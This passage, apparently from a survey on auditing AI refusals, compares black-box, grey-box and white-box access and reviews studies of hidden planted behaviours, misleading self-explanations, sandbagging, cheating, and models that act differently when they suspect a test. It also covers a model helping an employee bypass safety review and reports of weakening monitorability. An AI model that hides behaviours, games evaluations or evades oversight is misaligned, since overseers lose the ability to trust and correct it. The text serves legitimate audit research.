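Zhong and colleagues made 720 fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B to see what real tools add. Each version learned a hidden rule for one of three decisions: whether to buy a car, choose a movie or violate a safety policy. Every case described ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. For example, a model's rule might be to violate the policy only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was high.

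A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and another third learned to give confident explanations based on irrelevant facts. The rest had no training in explanation. An agent built from two GPT models saw ten decisions by each tested model and predicted that model's decisions in other cases. In most conditions, the agent also received either the tested model's explanation or the output of one internal tool. The table shows how often the agent's predictions were right.

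| Evidence added to the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
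| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any internal tool, though relevance patching still improved on the ten decisions alone by 6.4 points. No agent in this comparison received both an explanation and a tool's output, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tool adds anything to a truthful explanation.

When explanations were missing or misleading, the two gradient methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools made almost no difference. Each accuracy has a 90 percent interval of about 2 points either way, but all the methods were tested on the same models and the same ten decisions, so the differences between them are more reliable than these intervals suggest.

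The gain from relevance patching was about 10 points when the agent saw only three decisions, and it shrank as the agent saw more. Internal evidence is therefore most useful when replies are scarce. The gain would probably be smaller still for a real auditor, who can choose each prompt based on earlier replies, whereas the agent couldn't choose which decisions to see.

Gradients helped more with identifying the facts behind a decision. Without explanations, relevance patching raised the F1 score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. The other tools failed because their scores mostly reflected what a prompt was about, a problem that also affects studies of refusal. In the logit lens scores, the identity of the fact being scored explained 47 percent of the variance, and whether the rule used that fact explained only another 2 percent. For relevance patching, the figures were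 3 and 56 percent.

None of the decisions was a refusal, so these results apply to refusal only by analogy. The analogy depends on how truthfully models explain their refusals. In the steering experiments by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B kept refusing the same prompts while its stated reasons changed, so auditors should not assume that a model's explanations are truthful. Gradient methods may therefore be worth trying on refusals, though results from a small model with artificial rules can't show how much they would help.

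### Searching for planted behaviors

The agent in *Pando* knew what it had to predict, but an auditor often has to discover what is wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of discovery with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further to make it less likely to admit the behavior.

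An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model, usually with one additional tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right. There were 16 runs per model, or 896 runs per tool.

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools changed how the agent prompted the model:

- **Text completion**, in which the model continues a text outside the chat format, reached 58.0 percent.
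- **User sampling**, in which the model writes the user's next message, reached 53.2 percent.
- **Prefilling** reached 51.6 percent.

These figures are for assisted versions of the methods, in which another language model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results to the agent. When the agent had to use the methods on its own, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a text completion tool, the agent never used it.

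Sheshadri and colleagues call these tools black-box because the tools don't read activations. But all three require control over the format of the model's input, which ordinary chat services don't provide. An outside auditor could therefore be unable to use the best tools in the study, even though none of them needs the weights.

The effect of internal tools depended on how the models had been trained. One group had learned its behaviors from documents describing them and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. On these models, success rose from 40.2 percent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 percent with five internal tools. Assisted text completion reached 86.6 percent on them, perhaps because it resembles the documents used in training. On models with the stronger training against confession, internal tools lowered success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 points.

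A tool can lower success by giving the agent false leads. Steering the models toward honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and success with this tool was only 22.3 percent. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, might filter out such false leads. The comparison therefore measures how well the tools work with one particular agent.

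Internal tools revealed some behaviors that chat alone usually missed. Among the models trained on documents, chat alone identified one model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. This rose to 8 with a sparse autoencoder and to 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Assisted prefilling, which doesn't use activations, identified the behavior in 15 runs.

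Only one of the 14 behaviors, withholding information from users who might harm animals, closely resembles avoidance. Chat alone identified it in 60 of 64 runs. Avoidance that depends on who is asking could be much harder to find. Another behavior was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed it, and none of the internal tools helped. Assisted user sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs in the two groups with milder training, because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Similarly, a model that refused only certain users might pass an audit that never imitated them.

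*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Sheshadri et al., December 2025) reports that black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### Behavior that nobody planted

Planted behaviors may leave unusually clear traces, because researchers add them with narrow training. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behavior that arose without such training. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 replies to each. A language model picked out something unexpected in the replies, and an agent then edited the prompt to find the cause.

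In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies, so the original names probably caused the error.

The researchers then tested whether internal tools help predict the effects of such edits. A predictor read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change how often the behavior occurred. The correct answer was yes if the rate had moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it had moved by at most 15. The predictor could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

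None of the three tools improved the predictions for Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B, and this was true of predictors from three model families. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behavior, but not the link between them. Among the edits that changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's output included a causal connection in only 0.6 percent of cases.

The test covered only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other interventions because these could come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. An auditor, however, can edit the prompt and see what happens, which requires only black-box access. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars.

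One of the study's examples is close to refusal, though refusal was not its focus. A model had helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight, and the investigation traced this to a line in the system prompt instructing the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". Liu, Yu and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on refusals by changing only the place names in political requests. Editing the prompt therefore takes fewer resources than reading activations and gives more conclusive evidence of which part of a prompt triggers a refusal.

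### Where outputs are not enough

The direct evidence on refusal also favors studying outputs over activations for many questions. When censored models classified their own replies, for instance, they detected untruthful answers at least as well as activation probes did. But three kinds of work on the model itself cannot be done with prompts alone.

An auditor must be able to change a model's activations to find out whether its refusals about crime and its refusals about missing information depend on the same direction. Activation analysis can also help show whether a model that answers a harmful request failed to recognize the harm or recognized it without refusing, and the fix depends on which of these happened. This supports the complaint in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that black-box tests give developers little help in fixing the problems they find.

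The DangerLens models refused almost identically before fine-tuning, which weakened refusals faster in some models than in others. To measure how quickly refusals weaken, an auditor needs permission to fine-tune the model but not access to its weights, because the developer can run the training. OpenAI, for example, has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without releasing its weights.

Randomly drawn prompts can bound a model's average refusal rate, but they provide little evidence about the worst case. With access to the weights, an auditor can also use gradients to search for rare failures, though finding none doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

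Auditors can do activation analysis without holding a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes "de facto white-box access", in which auditors send computations to the developer's servers and receive the results. For refusal, such a service might return each prompt's projection onto a refusal direction and let the auditor ablate that direction. The service would need limits, because some combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct the model. Auditors could instead work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 such inspectors.

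### Models that notice tests

Cen and Alur argue that black-box results are certain to match how an AI system behaves in practice, since software, unlike a company's hiring staff, can't misreport its preferences to an auditor. This assumption is doubtful for recent models, because some can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

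A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the work very tentative, and because it concerns cheating, it applies to refusal only by analogy.

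If refusals did respond in this way, a behavioral map could be precise and wrong. Suppose a model refuses 95 percent of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 70 percent otherwise. If it suspects a test on 80 percent of the auditor's prompts but on only 5 percent of real ones, then

measured refusal rate = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90

refusal rate in use = 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.71

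More replies would make the estimate of 0.90 more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.71. The auditor can add or remove signs that a prompt is a test and see whether refusals change, as peralice did with cheating, but can't be sure they have removed every sign. Prompts taken from real conversations should reduce the problem.

White-box access only partly solves the problem that a model may refuse differently when it detects a test. If a researcher could find a direction for test detection, ablating it might show how the model refuses when it doesn't detect a test. But the ablation could also change other things, so the researcher would have to check the result against refusals in real use. Reading activations without ablating anything doesn't avoid the problem, because the activations, like replies, come from a model that may have detected the test.

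Outputs may become less informative in other ways. Models now commonly monitor other models by reading their actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in models the institute tests before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

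### What outside evaluators can see now

Some evaluators now have far more than black-box access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

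Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and talk to employees. Much of this is what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls outside-the-box access, meaning information about how a company developed a system and uses it. This information could help auditors establish whether the company intended a refusal, which neither the model's replies nor its weights can show. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

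Redactions can greatly reduce what the public learns from such access. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but an audit of refusals that relied on internal evidence could face the same problem. Results from a public model's replies are easier to check because others can send the same prompts. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

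### Audit questions and the access they require

The table lists the least access needed for a useful answer to each question. "By analogy" marks evidence that does not come from refusals or other avoidance.

| Audit question | Least access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model refuse a set of prompts? | Black-box | Larsen measured this with repeated replies, though judges disagreed on about a tenth of the labels |
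| How likely is a rare refusal on one prompt? | Grey-box | In the two-token example, one query replaces about 1,060 replies |
| Which topics does it refuse that nobody listed? | Black-box plus prefilling | The crawler found 30 of 36 known topics in Tulu-3-8B |
| Does it omit facts or slant its answers? | Black-box plus reliable reference facts | Casademunt and colleagues detected untruthful replies about as well without activations as with them, or better |
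| What in the prompt triggers a refusal? | Black-box | Liu and colleagues changed only place names; by analogy, Karvonen and colleagues found causes by editing prompts |
| Does it refuse in words but act through tools? | Black-box plus a record of tool calls | Gupta and colleagues found unsafe calls on 10 to 52 percent of requests that models had refused in chat |
| Does it have a hidden behavior that nobody has described? | Black-box plus control over the input format, in many cases | By analogy, Sheshadri and colleagues had most success with assisted prompting tools |
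| Does it act differently when it suspects a test? | Black-box for known signs of a test; no form of access gives a complete answer | By analogy, peralice changed one model's cheating rate with a single sentence |
| Did the model refuse, or did a separate filter? | Information from the provider, or the weights | Li and colleagues found blocked exchanges only in models behind a provider's service |
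| Did the developers intend the refusal? | Training data and internal documents | Tulu-3's published training data revealed its intended refusals |
| How easily would fine-tuning weaken its refusals? | Permission to fine-tune | The DangerLens models differed only after retraining |
| Do two types of refusal share an internal cause? | White-box, or a service that runs interventions | Joad and colleagues ablated directions for eleven categories of prompts |
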